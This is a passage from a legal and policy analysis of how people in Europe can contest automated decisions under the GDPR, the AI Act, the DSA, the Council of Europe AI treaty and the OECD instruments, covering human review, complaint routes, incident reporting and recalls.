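Two of the columns in that table depend on national laws, some of which do not exist yet. Member states had to adopt their rules on consumer credit by 20 November 2025, a year before the rules were to apply, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a blog on financial regulation. France issued its implementing ordinance in September 2025. In a country that has missed the deadline, an applicant refused by a private bank's loan officer may have no right to a review.

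The Platform Work Directive is further behind. The deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) described progress across the EU in August as slow. The Czech government had by then published a draft law, but expected its main provisions to apply only from 1 January 2027. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (DLA Piper, 2026). A Czech courier whose account a platform suspends in December 2026 therefore has to rely on the GDPR, which has no two-week deadline and no duty to repair the system.

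### The Council of Europe's recommendation of 2020

Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1, which the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted on 8 April 2020, calls for a hearing, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision. It also calls for challenges to be affordable and for the right to contest to be easy to enforce.

Article 22(3) of the GDPR does not clearly provide for the possibility of a non-automated decision. An employee who checks the software's result and lets it stand has arguably intervened, and the organisation has met its duty under the GDPR. Under the recommendation, the applicant should be able to have a human make the decision instead. The recommendation's ban on waiving the right is also useful, because a bank could otherwise put a waiver in its standard terms. The consumer credit directive contains a similar ban.

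The recommendation also extends the right to groups and calls for people to be able to enforce it "before, during and after deployment". A system has made no decisions before deployment, so a challenge at that stage cannot be about correcting one. The recommendation therefore goes beyond correction in when people can bring a challenge and what they can challenge. But it does not specify who should hear a challenge before deployment or whether that body could stop the system, and it leaves the procedure to governments, which have no legal duty to create one.

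### How the Framework Convention lost its right to human review

The Council of Europe's AI treaty could have made part of this binding. According to its Explanatory Report, the negotiators took the 2020 recommendation into account, and the early drafts included a right to human review. *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* (Amoroso, 2025) traces what happened to that right.

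In December 2021, the committee that prepared for the treaty asked for a mandatory right to human review of public-sector decisions that an AI system takes or informs. The chair of the negotiating committee included such a right in the first draft, of 30 June 2022. The right covered decisions that AI had taken or substantially informed, if they could affect human rights or a person's "legal rights and interests". The draft also provided for the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a human alongside or instead of an AI system. Both provisions remained in January 2023.

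The negotiators had removed the right to review by the July 2023 draft and the option of dealing with a human by the December 2023 draft. Only a bracketed phrase about the importance of human review or oversight remained, and they removed it in the last round. The final Article 15 requires procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights, but does not name any.

In March 2024 the Council of Europe's own Commissioner for Human Rights called for an explicit safeguard. In April its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, asked for the words "human review" to be added to Article 15. The Assembly's rapporteur, Ævarsdóttir (2024), argued in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the words were all the more important because the article had such a high threshold. She did not want governments to conclude that people need no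 human review when a system affects their rights and interests less severely. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty in May without the change.

The threshold by itself reduces protection. If the negotiators had kept the first draft's phrase "legal rights and interests", a refused loan applicant could reasonably have argued that the treaty covered her, at least against a public lender.

It is hard to establish who wanted the right removed, because the drafting group met behind closed doors. Ævarsdóttir attended the plenary meetings but not the drafting sessions, which were open only to potential parties to the treaty. Amoroso cites press reports that the United States led the opposition to binding language on human involvement, and critics who thought the concession was made to get states outside Europe to sign. This account is plausible, but it rests on journalists' sources, not on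 any public record of the negotiations.

### Whether human rights law still implies a duty

Amoroso argues that states have a duty to ensure human oversight even though the treaty no longer mentions it. He first considers the Explanatory Report, where human oversight, including human review before or after the decision, is the only example of an effective safeguard under Article 15. He concedes that this does not create an obligation, since by its own terms the report has no authority to interpret the treaty, and it says only that safeguards "should" include oversight.

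His main argument therefore comes from general human rights law, and has roughly four steps:

1. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to adopt effective rules that minimise foreseeable risks to human rights.
2. An AI system that takes or substantially informs decisions about people's rights can be such a risk, because it makes errors that are difficult to predict.
3. Humans make mistakes too, but of a different kind, because they understand what a decision means, and so they can catch many of the system's errors.
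4. No technical safeguard can replace this contribution at present, so states must require it.

The first step is well established, although the case law developed around dangerous industries and environmental hazards. The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth steps, which are factual claims. If reviewers rarely catch a system's errors, requiring human review does little to reduce the risk. The fourth step also depends on what AI systems can do, so the duty could weaken as automated checks improve. A duty based on human dignity would be more stable in this respect. Lyons and colleagues mention that some scholars defend human review on this ground, as a way of respecting the person whatever its effect on accuracy.

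There is also a legal difficulty, because the Strasbourg court usually lets states choose how to meet a positive obligation (a duty to act). A government could argue that it contains the risk through testing, audits and ordinary appeals. The Explanatory Report partly supports this argument because it allows parties to rely on existing measures.

Even if Amoroso is right, the implied duty would give people less than the first draft did. The first draft gave the affected person a right to review, but human oversight can consist of an official approving each decision before it takes effect, without hearing from anybody. A state could therefore respect the duty and still leave a welfare claimant with nobody to send her documents to.

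### How often reviewers change a result

The DSA requires platforms to publish the number of complaints they receive, what they decide, the median time they take to decide and how often they reverse their decisions. These figures are useful but easy to misread. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users complain about 20,000 of the removals, and reviewers restore 6,000 posts. The platform has reversed 30% of the contested removals but only 0.6% of all removals. Neither figure is its error rate, because many users with a good case never complain.

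A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous. If reviewers reverse 5% of contested removals, it may be that 5% were wrong and the reviewers found them all, or that half were wrong and the reviewers found one in ten. To tell which, somebody independent would have to re-examine a sample of the decisions the reviewers confirmed. The outside dispute bodies under the DSA re-examine only the cases users bring to them.

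Experiments show more directly how people treat a system's advice, and the results are mixed. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies of clinicians who used computerised advice and pooled the suitable ones. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, in which people saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whatever its source. The third, with civil servants, did not reproduce that pattern, but it took place shortly after a national scandal over discriminatory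 fraud detection in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

The comparison with human experts is only partly reassuring for a person who wants a review, because a reviewer who defers to a computer's wrong advice is no more useful to her if they would defer just as readily to a colleague's.

A field experiment in selective college admissions is more encouraging. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) randomly varied which model's score an admissions officer saw, using models that were about equally good but disagreed with each other (predictive multiplicity). The scores for the same applicant differed substantially, yet the officers' decisions hardly changed with them. The officers seem to have treated the score as one piece of information among many. If they had simply followed it, an applicant's chances would have depended on which model's score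 they happened to see.

These officers were experts with a full file and a tradition of judging the whole application, unlike a bank employee with a queue of complaints and a score on the screen. The officers, like the participants in the Dutch experiments, were also making first decisions. A reviewer knows that somebody objects and may have new evidence, which should make her more willing to depart from the system, but she also has to tell her own employer that it was wrong. It is not obvious which effect is stronger.

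According to Amoroso, useful oversight requires that reviewers be trained in how the particular system tends to fail, beyond their knowledge of lending or welfare law, and that they have information they can understand about why it produced a result. He also cites studies of organisational pressure showing that staff who are short of time, afraid of blame or used to deferring to superiors are less likely to override a system, particularly if their employer records and punishes their mistakes. The Platform Work Directive partly addresses this by protecting oversight staff from dismissal. The GDPR guidelines require that a reviewer have authority to change a decision, but an employee with that authority may still hesitate to use it if she knows her manager counts the reversals.

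### What people want from a reviewer

People subject to algorithmic decisions generally say they prefer a human reviewer. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that this is because people expect a human to be easier to influence. In their online study, the preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. Wanting to influence the decision is a good reason to want a human reviewer, but it has little to do with accuracy. If reviewers can be influenced, applicants who argue well will probably benefit, and they may not be the ones the system misjudged.

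The preference is also conditional. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a US study of who should make initial decisions, found that people often chose an algorithm when it offered them some benefit over a human. Benefits and drawbacks influenced them even more than relative accuracy did, and they tended to stay with whichever decision-maker the researchers had initially assigned. If the same holds for reviews, many people would accept an instant automated check instead of a three-week human review, especially if the organisation made the automated check the default. Lyons and colleagues mention Marco Almada's proposal for a middle option, in which a trusted third party's algorithm reviews the decision. This could be quick and more independent than a review by the bank's own staff, but on its own it would not count as human intervention under the GDPR.

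The people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed in Amsterdam wanted to talk with officials and to see who in the administration was responsible for what. The contact person under the Platform Work Directive comes closest to offering such a discussion. A courier may learn from this person why the app suspended her, but the rules on review do not oblige the platform to tell her who chose the system or who could decide to stop using it.

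## Complaints to authorities and review by courts

If a bank reviews a loan refusal and stands by it, the applicant can complain to a regulator or sue, and in a few fields she can ask an independent body for an opinion. The duties that any of these bodies has to her depend little on its power over the AI system. Market surveillance authorities under the AI Act, for example, can take a system off the market, but the Act does not oblige them to tell a complainant what they did with her complaint.

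The table lists the main routes, assuming that the Framework Convention is in force.

| Route | Who may use it | What the complainant is owed | Order against the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority (GDPR, Article 77) | The person whose data are at issue | News of progress or outcome within three months | Possible, including a ban |
| Court claim against the organisation (GDPR, Article 79) | The same person | A judgment | Mostly limited to her own data |
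| Market surveillance authority (AI Act, Article 85) | Anyone | No reply under the Act | Possible |
| Fundamental rights body (AI Act, Article 77) | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Only under the body's other powers |
| National authority under the Framework Convention, Article 14(2)(c) | Persons concerned | An effective possibility to complain | Depends on national law |
| European Court of Human Rights | Victims of a violation by a state | A decision or judgment | Rarely direct, but the state may have to change its practice |
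| Dispute body (DSA, Article 21) | Platform users and people who reported content | A non-binding decision, normally within 90 days | No |
| OECD national contact point | Interested persons and groups | An assessment and a public statement | No |

### Complaints and court claims under the GDPR

Article 77 of the GDPR lets a person complain to a data protection authority, free of charge, if she believes that an organisation has processed her data unlawfully. The authority must investigate as far as appropriate and tell her about the progress and outcome. If a bank refused her a loan because of an automated credit score, the authority can order the bank to correct her file, explain the score or have an employee reconsider the refusal. It can also restrict or ban the processing behind the scoring system, which would protect other applicants too. It cannot grant the loan, because the GDPR does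 not regulate who should get credit.

Authorities sometimes use the wider powers. In 2021 Italy's authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho 2.6 million euros and ordered it to change how its algorithms managed couriers, including by letting couriers contest decisions. But the Italian case began with an inspection, and a complainant cannot insist on such an order. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that an authority that finds an infringement need not use its corrective powers where this is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate. The court's case involved a savings bank that had already disciplined an employee for looking at a customer's data without permission.

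Article 78 protects complainants against an inactive authority. If a person complains on 1 March and has heard nothing about progress or outcome by 1 June, she can take the authority to court. However, a letter reporting some progress seems to meet the deadline, even if the investigation then takes years. New procedural rules will set time limits from April 2027, normally 15 months for an investigation, but only for cross-border cases.

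She can also ask a court to review the authority's decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that courts must review such decisions in full. The case concerned two people whom German courts had released from their remaining debts after insolvency. They complained that SCHUFA, the credit bureau, kept this information for three years, although the public register deleted it after six months. The authority in Hesse rejected their complaints. The Court of Justice did not accept the view, put to it by the German court, that a complaint resembles a petition and that judges can therefore check only whether the authority has dealt with it. It also held that SCHUFA could not keep the data for longer than the public register did. SCHUFA had already shortened the period to six months for everyone while the case was pending, so the two complaints probably helped to change the data behind many other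 people's scores.

Article 79 lets a person sue the organisation directly, usually in the country where she lives, even while her complaint to the authority is still open. The GDPR requires the organisation to show that it follows the rules on data, which helps a claimant who cannot see inside the system. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator should also have to prove that the decision was fair. That would help claimants considerably more, but the GDPR does not require it.

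A court order against the system is harder to get. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about a bank that had sent a message about a job applicant's salary to the wrong person. It held that the GDPR itself does not entitle people to an order against future infringements if they are not asking for erasure of their data, although national law may. Even where it does, the order would normally cover only the claimant's data, so a bank could go on scoring everyone else.

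### What Article 85 of the AI Act promises

The AI Act allows a wider range of complainants. Steptoe notes that companies and other legal persons can also complain, and that complainants need no specific interest or legal standing. Suppose a journalist discovers that an employer uses AI to read candidates' emotions in job interviews, which the Act prohibits except for medical or safety reasons. The journalist can complain without having applied for a job there.

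The Act gives complainants few guarantees. Under the current text of Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, complaints "shall be taken into account" in market surveillance, and authorities handle them under procedures they establish themselves. The article sets no deadline, does not require authorities to report the outcome, and provides no right to go to court if an authority fails to act.

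Complaints under Article 85 of the AI Act follow the model of product safety law. An inspector who hears that a toy has a sharp edge checks the toy but does not settle the parent's dispute with the shop. One advantage is that the authority can start with the most dangerous systems instead of the most persistent complainants. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* accordingly describes complaints from individuals as essential to effective enforcement. But this model also makes an Article 85 complaint much like a petition, whereas the Court of Justice has refused to treat GDPR complaints as petitions.

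Suppose a rejected job candidate complains about recruitment software to both the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, and neither replies. After three months she can sue the data protection authority, but the AI Act gives her no such claim against the market surveillance authority. National administrative law may help her, depending on where she lives. The EU legislature had a better model in Article 53 of the DSA, which gives someone who complains to a national regulator about a platform the right to be heard and to learn the status of the complaint.

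An authority that does act can, according to the Commission, obtain documentation, data sets and source code, and request corrective measures. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a breach of a deployer's duties under Article 26, such as the duty to notify people, it is 15 million euros or 3%. For smaller companies, the maximum in each case is the fixed sum or the percentage, whichever is lower.

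The list of infringements with fixed maximum fines does not include refusing to explain a decision under Article 86. Member states must still provide penalties for infringements in general, so the risk to an employer that ignores a candidate's request may vary between countries. Fines do not compensate the candidate, but when deciding on a fine, an authority must consider whether the employer has mitigated the harm to those affected. This gives the employer some reason to reopen the candidate's case.

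### Complaints to the AI Office

Some complaints go instead to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. It has sole responsibility for most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also supervises AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. These include Facebook, YouTube and Google Search, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A national authority would normally still supervise a bank's scoring system.

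The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* requires people to give their names, state the country of the incident and describe the alleged infringement in detail. They receive a reference number, and the AI Office tells them if the complaint is outside its remit. The tool's page includes no commitment to tell them what happens to a complaint within that remit.

The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act gives national authorities a stronger position than individuals when they ask the AI Office to act. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, the AI Office "may" act on an individual's complaint. If a national market surveillance authority sends a reasoned request, however, the AI Office must reply within four months, saying whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. If it does use them, it must also report major developments and the outcome. A complainant might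 therefore do better to persuade her national authority to send a request, although the authority does not have to do so.

The company under investigation can see the AI Office's file, apart from confidential material, and can offer commitments that end the case. The amendment gives the complainant neither access to the file nor a say in the commitments, but she may be able to read the outcome, because the AI Office must publish its decisions. Those decisions can affect the AI system itself, since the AI Office can order a company to comply and impose daily penalties until it does. It can also fine the companies it supervises for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, which presumably includes Article 86.

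### Whether the EU Charter fills the gap

Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy before a court to everyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. The Court of Justice has held that people can rely on Article 47 without a more specific rule. If a market surveillance authority ignores someone's complaint, whether the article helps her depends on which right she thinks has been violated.

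Her safest argument is that Article 85 entitles her to submit a complaint and obliges the authority to take it into account. If an authority refused to register complaints at all, a national court could plausibly use Article 47 to intervene. But an authority can take her complaint into account and still decide to inspect hospital software first, so this argument would not get her an investigation.

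The complainant could go further and argue that the authority failed to protect her from the infringement itself. She would then have to show that the provision infringed protects individuals. The ban on social scoring surely does, but a duty to keep technical documentation may not. The government could also reply that she should sue the company. Recital 170 of the AI Act supports this reply, stating that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI systems adversely affect. Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an effective remedy, but that remedy need not be a claim against the regulator.

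The recital seems too optimistic where only the AI Act protects the person. Suppose a recruiter rejected a candidate with the help of a high-risk system, and the employer refuses to explain the decision. Because a human took part, the GDPR's right to an explanation probably does not apply. Once Article 86 has effect, the candidate will have a right to an explanation from the employer, and Article 47 of the Charter should oblige the national courts to hear her claim. She would still have no right to an answer from the authority. The journalist in the earlier example could not use Article 47, because nobody violated the journalist's own rights.

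People who write to the AI Office are slightly better off, because the Charter entitles anyone who writes to an EU institution to a reply, though the reply need not be a decision on the complaint. A complainant who sued in the EU courts for failure to act would probably lose, since the AI Office has no duty to address a decision to her. The European Ombudsman can criticise the AI Office for ignoring a complainant but cannot order it to investigate.

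### Fundamental rights bodies and missing authorities

Article 77 of the AI Act, which is unrelated to Article 77 of the GDPR, gives additional powers to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights. Each member state decides which of its bodies qualify. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Nine bodies to supervise EU's AI Act*, Ireland chose nine, including the Data Protection Commission, the Human Rights and Equality Commission and the Ombudsman for Children.

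The Future of Life Institute's *Article 77* shows the article's original and amended wording. Originally, a public body that protects fundamental rights could directly request documents about the high-risk systems in Annex III and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the 2026 amendment, the article no longer mentions Annex III, but the body has to request the documents from the market surveillance authority. That authority must provide them without undue delay, getting them from the provider or deployer if necessary. A recital adds that these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to approach companies directly.

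If the documents are not enough to establish whether somebody's rights were infringed, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system. If the software missed a candidate's foreign licence, for example, a test could show how often it misses such licences. The body must keep what it obtains confidential, so it may not be able to give the candidate the evidence.

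Article 77 does not create a complaint procedure or a power to stop a system, so the national law that governs the body determines whether a candidate can get an inquiry started and what can result from it. A data protection authority could use its GDPR powers to ban the processing, while an ombudsman can usually only recommend a change.

Euronews (2025) reported that Italy and Hungary had missed the November 2024 deadline for naming these bodies. By 17 June 2026 all 27 member states had done so, according to the Future of Life Institute. The number ranges from one body in Hungary and Latvia to 20 in Belgium, Germany and Spain.

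EU governments have been slow to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute counted only nine states that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the organisations that certify AI systems. Another 12 had made partial progress, and six, including Austria and Belgium, had designated neither. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in March that the Commission's list had contact points for eight countries.

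The count of nine somewhat understates what complainants can do. Spain, for instance, lacks only a notifying authority, which complainants do not need, and has a market surveillance authority. But the amendment to Article 77 makes the remaining delays more harmful, because an equality body using its new powers has nobody to send its request to in a country without a market surveillance authority.

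### The Framework Convention and the Strasbourg court

Article 14(2)(c) of the Framework Convention requires states to give people an effective possibility to complain to "competent authorities". Each state chooses these authorities and may use existing ones. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, an effective remedy must be able to directly remedy the situation. That would exclude a complaints office that only collects statistics, but the treaty does not require authorities to have the power to stop a system.

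The treaty also requires states to have independent and impartial oversight mechanisms with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. People may be able to complain to these mechanisms. The Explanatory Report allows a government to place them inside its own departments, provided that they are sufficiently independent in practice. A claimant challenging a welfare ministry's system might reasonably doubt the independence of a body inside that ministry.

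If a state provides no proper complaint procedure, the affected person cannot take the matter to an international body under the treaty. The Council of Europe's Conference of the Parties, in which the governments themselves sit, supervises the treaty. Each government must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, but its recommendations are not binding, and states settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The Conference may hold public hearings, where campaigners could draw attention to a faulty system, but it cannot decide an individual's case.

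The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is part of the Council of Europe and separate from the EU's Court of Justice. Anyone who claims that one of the Council's 46 member states has violated her rights under the European Convention on Human Rights can apply to the court after exhausting national remedies and within four months of the final national decision. She cannot sue a private bank there, but she can argue that the state failed to protect her from it.

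She also cannot base her application on the AI treaty alone. The treaty may still help her, because the court often uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the human rights convention. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, expects the treaty's principles to help human rights law develop. This seems plausible, but the court usually leaves the choice of safeguards to states, so it may be slow to derive detailed duties from such general principles.

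The European Court of Human Rights has already decided a case about AI, *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), in which Moscow police had used facial recognition to identify and locate a peaceful protester. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him compensation. Russia had left the Council of Europe by then, so the judgment probably did little to restrain the use of facial recognition there.

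Where a state complies, one application can have much wider effects. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), two people who had not been convicted objected to the police keeping their fingerprints and DNA profiles. The court found a violation. Parliament later changed the law, and the authorities deleted more than 1.7 million DNA profiles. The database was not an AI system, but if it had been, the state would still have had to remove the cause of the violation, under the supervision of the other governments through the Committee of Ministers. The process can be slow, as the British deletions came in 2013, about twelve years after the two arrests.

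### Dispute bodies for online platforms

Users of online platforms have a quicker option under Article 21 of the DSA. If a platform's software removes a photograph and the platform confirms the removal, the user can go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent of the platforms. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the body should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases. The platform must take part in good faith, but the decision does not bind it, and the user can still go to court.

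According to the European Commission, the bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, though users choose which cases to bring. Some reversals happened more because the platform didn't cooperate than because it made a mistake. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the busiest bodies, has decided many cases for the user by default because the platform did not supply the disputed content.

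Dispute bodies' decisions are not binding, so their effect depends on how often platforms follow them. The DSA requires platforms to publish the share of decisions they follow, which makes it harder for them to ignore the bodies quietly. But even a platform that follows every decision only has to restore posts or accounts. A dispute body that keeps seeing the same error cannot order the platform to fix its moderation software.

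### The OECD's national contact points

The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises include a complaints procedure, unlike its more recent recommendation on AI. The guidelines set out standards of conduct that governments recommend to companies on human rights, employment and other matters. Since a 2023 update, these standards have included checking for harm from the technology that companies develop, sell or use. Each of the roughly fifty governments that adhere to the guidelines must run a national contact point, which handles complaints about companies.

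A trade union or a rejected candidate could complain that a multinational's recruitment software discriminates, even in a country with no law on AI. The contact point assesses whether the complaint merits further examination, offers mediation and publishes a statement at the end. Because the complaint can concern the company's general conduct, mediation could produce an agreement to change or withdraw the software. But the contact point cannot make the company take part, award compensation or order it to stop using the software.

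A British case about surveillance software shows how much depends on the company. Privacy International and other groups complained that Gamma International had supplied spyware that Bahrain used against activists. The contact point could not establish whether Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but in a 2015 statement it criticised the company's approach to human rights and recommended improvements.

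## Malfunctioning systems: reporting, repair and compensation

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to flag doubtful claims, and its supplier states in the documentation that the software wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants. Out of 1,000 honest claimants, it will flag about 40. Each of them may get a wrong decision even though the software works as described. If a faulty update then raises the number to 120, the software is malfunctioning, but a claimant flagged after the update can't tell whether the old version would have flagged her too.

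The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) similarly says that a system malfunctions if it does not perform as intended or does not meet the performance the provider stated in the technical documentation. The draft also lists "misclassifications" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, so the boundary is not very clear.

The claimant can contest the decision about her in either case, but the AI Act leaves repairing the software almost entirely to companies and authorities. Their procedures can change or stop a system, which most rights to contest cannot do, but the people affected have hardly any part in them. The EU's main law on compensation for faulty products lets individuals sue, but not for a lost benefit.

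### From a fault to a recall

The procedure for a high-risk system begins with monitoring after sale. The European Commission's *Article 72*, as amended, requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this should let providers learn from experience and correct faults in time. The data "may" come from deployers or other sources. If a benefits agency uses the system, a sensible provider would ask it how many flagged claimants objected and how many of those were right, but Article 72 does not require this. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, and could usefully include these two numbers.

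Providers must also have a quality management system, with procedures for reporting incidents and communicating with stakeholders. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* counts these procedures among the factors that affect whether people can contest decisions. The procedures may give a claimant an address to write to, but they don't oblige the provider to answer.

If monitoring or a deployer's message reveals a serious incident, the provider must report it to the market surveillance authority. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

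- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a likely causal link between the system and the incident, and at most 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several member states. Under the draft guidance, a deployer should tell the provider within 24 hours, and must report the incident itself if the provider does not answer within another 24 hours.

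For someone refused a loan, a job or a benefit, usually only the item on fundamental rights matters, and the European Commission interprets it narrowly in its draft guidance. Providers would have to report an infringement only if it significantly interferes with rights "on a large scale", as when recruitment software excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The Commission argues that Article 73 concerns serious incidents, and that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. This is a good reason for limiting reports to serious infringements, but a weaker one for requiring them to be large-scale, because a family that loses its home after a discriminatory refusal of benefits has suffered serious harm even if no other family is affected.

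The scale requirement also has a practical drawback. One of the draft's examples of indirect harm from AI is a person who is refused a loan because of an incorrect score. That refusal alone would presumably not be reportable. But the first of many such refusals looks like an isolated case, and often only the provider, which has data from all its customers, could recognise the pattern.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the causes. This protects evidence that a victim might later need, although Article 73 gives the victim no access to it. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights. An equality body that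 learns of a fault this way might look for the people affected.

The European Union's amending regulation requires providers of systems that the AI Office supervises to report to that office. The office forwards the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a company based in Ireland supplies software that harms a candidate in Portugal, this rule does not require anyone to tell the Portuguese authority.

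A provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, even if there has been no serious incident. Withdrawal only stops further supply, so existing customers can keep using the system, whereas a recall takes it out of service or returns it to the provider. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires the provider to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers, among others, but not the people about whom deployers have made decisions using the system.

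If the provider does nothing, the market surveillance authority can intervene. The European Commission's *Article 79* describes the procedure, which covers any AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights:

1. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, with particular attention to risks for vulnerable groups.
2. If it does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days.
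3. If the company fails to act adequately, the authority itself restricts or prohibits the system on the national market, or has it withdrawn or recalled.
4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, or 30 days for a prohibited practice, the measure counts as justified.

The company has procedural rights throughout, including a right to be heard, but the Act gives no such right to the people whose rights are at risk.

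Articles 72, 73 and 79 have formally applied since August 2026, but they will cover few high-risk systems before December 2027, when Article 20 also starts to apply to Annex III systems.

| Step | Who acts | Can an affected person start it? | Can she take part? | Will she learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | No, though her complaint may become part of the data | No | No |
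| Incident report (Article 73) | Provider, sometimes deployer | No, but she can alert either of them | No | No duty to tell her |
| Correction or recall (Article 20) | Provider | No, but she can alert the provider | No | Only if the deployer passes it on |
| Intervention (Article 79) | Market surveillance authority | Not by right; a complaint under Article 85 may prompt it | No right to be heard | No duty to tell her |

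None of the four articles reopens past decisions. If the supplier corrects the faulty update, the agency will flag fewer honest claimants next month. The 80 or so claimants flagged only because of the fault will still have to contest their decisions one by one, and they may not learn that they have grounds to do so before the time limit for an ordinary appeal expires.

EU law treats the buyer of a recalled toaster better than the benefits claimant. Under the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023, a company that recalls a consumer product must directly notify the affected consumers it can identify and offer a remedy such as repair, replacement or a refund. The claimant is not a customer of the software company, which probably doesn't know her name. But the agency does, and it could fairly easily comply with a duty to write to everyone whom the faulty version had flagged.

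### Why a complaint may stop at the deployer

Suppose an employer's recruitment software fails to recognise foreign licences because of a fault in a language model that the software company obtained from a third company. A rejected candidate complains to the employer because it is the only one of the three she has heard of.

Researchers call this the "many hands" problem. *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a research workshop, notes that a contested result may come from a chain of companies that contributed in different ways, leaving it unclear whom people are contesting and who has to respond. It draws on 2023 work by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, who described an "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a company can't see who else is involved. The proposal raises these questions for further research and does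 not measure how often complaints get lost, but the AI Act's rules suggest several places where this could happen.

The employer can solve the candidate's problem by reading her application again, and then has little reason to tell anyone. Article 26(5) will oblige it to inform the provider of serious incidents. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to people's rights, it must also inform the provider and the authority, and stop using the system. But one overlooked licence will rarely look like a serious incident or a sign of such a risk, so the provider will seldom learn about individual mistakes that the employer corrects quietly.

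If the complaint does reach the software company, it may need the model's developer to find the fault. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the software company needs. The July 2026 amendment improves this duty by expressly including suppliers of AI models and exposing companies to fines for breaching it. However, the agreement is a contract between the two companies, so the candidate is unlikely to see it or be able to enforce it.

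A complaint can also fail to lead to a repair because the employer has become the provider. This happens, for example, if the employer changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk, as when a manager sets up a chatbot to rank applicants. The original provider must then cooperate, which since the amendment expressly includes disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The candidate would then be complaining to a company that is legally responsible for the repair but may be unable to make it.

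A complaint to the market surveillance authority avoids some of these obstacles, because the authority can investigate companies the candidate has never heard of, although it has no duty to do so.

### Who may demand a repair under OECD principle 1.4

Since the 2024 revision, principle 1.4 of the OECD's recommendation has called for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to ensure that AI systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if they risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour. The principle is broader than Article 20 of the AI Act because it is not limited to high-risk systems and the behaviour need not break any rule.

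But the principle is only about having the means to stop a system, so a bank whose engineers can switch off its scoring model arguably satisfies it even if they ignore every complaint. Principle 1.4 also does not specify who decides that a repair is needed or give anyone a right to demand one. A refused applicant could cite it in a letter to the bank, or in a complaint about a multinational to one of the OECD's national contact points, but neither the bank nor the contact point would have to act on it. Articles 20 and 79 of the AI Act are more useful because they at least identify a company that must repair the system and an authority that can make it do so.

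### The new Product Liability Directive

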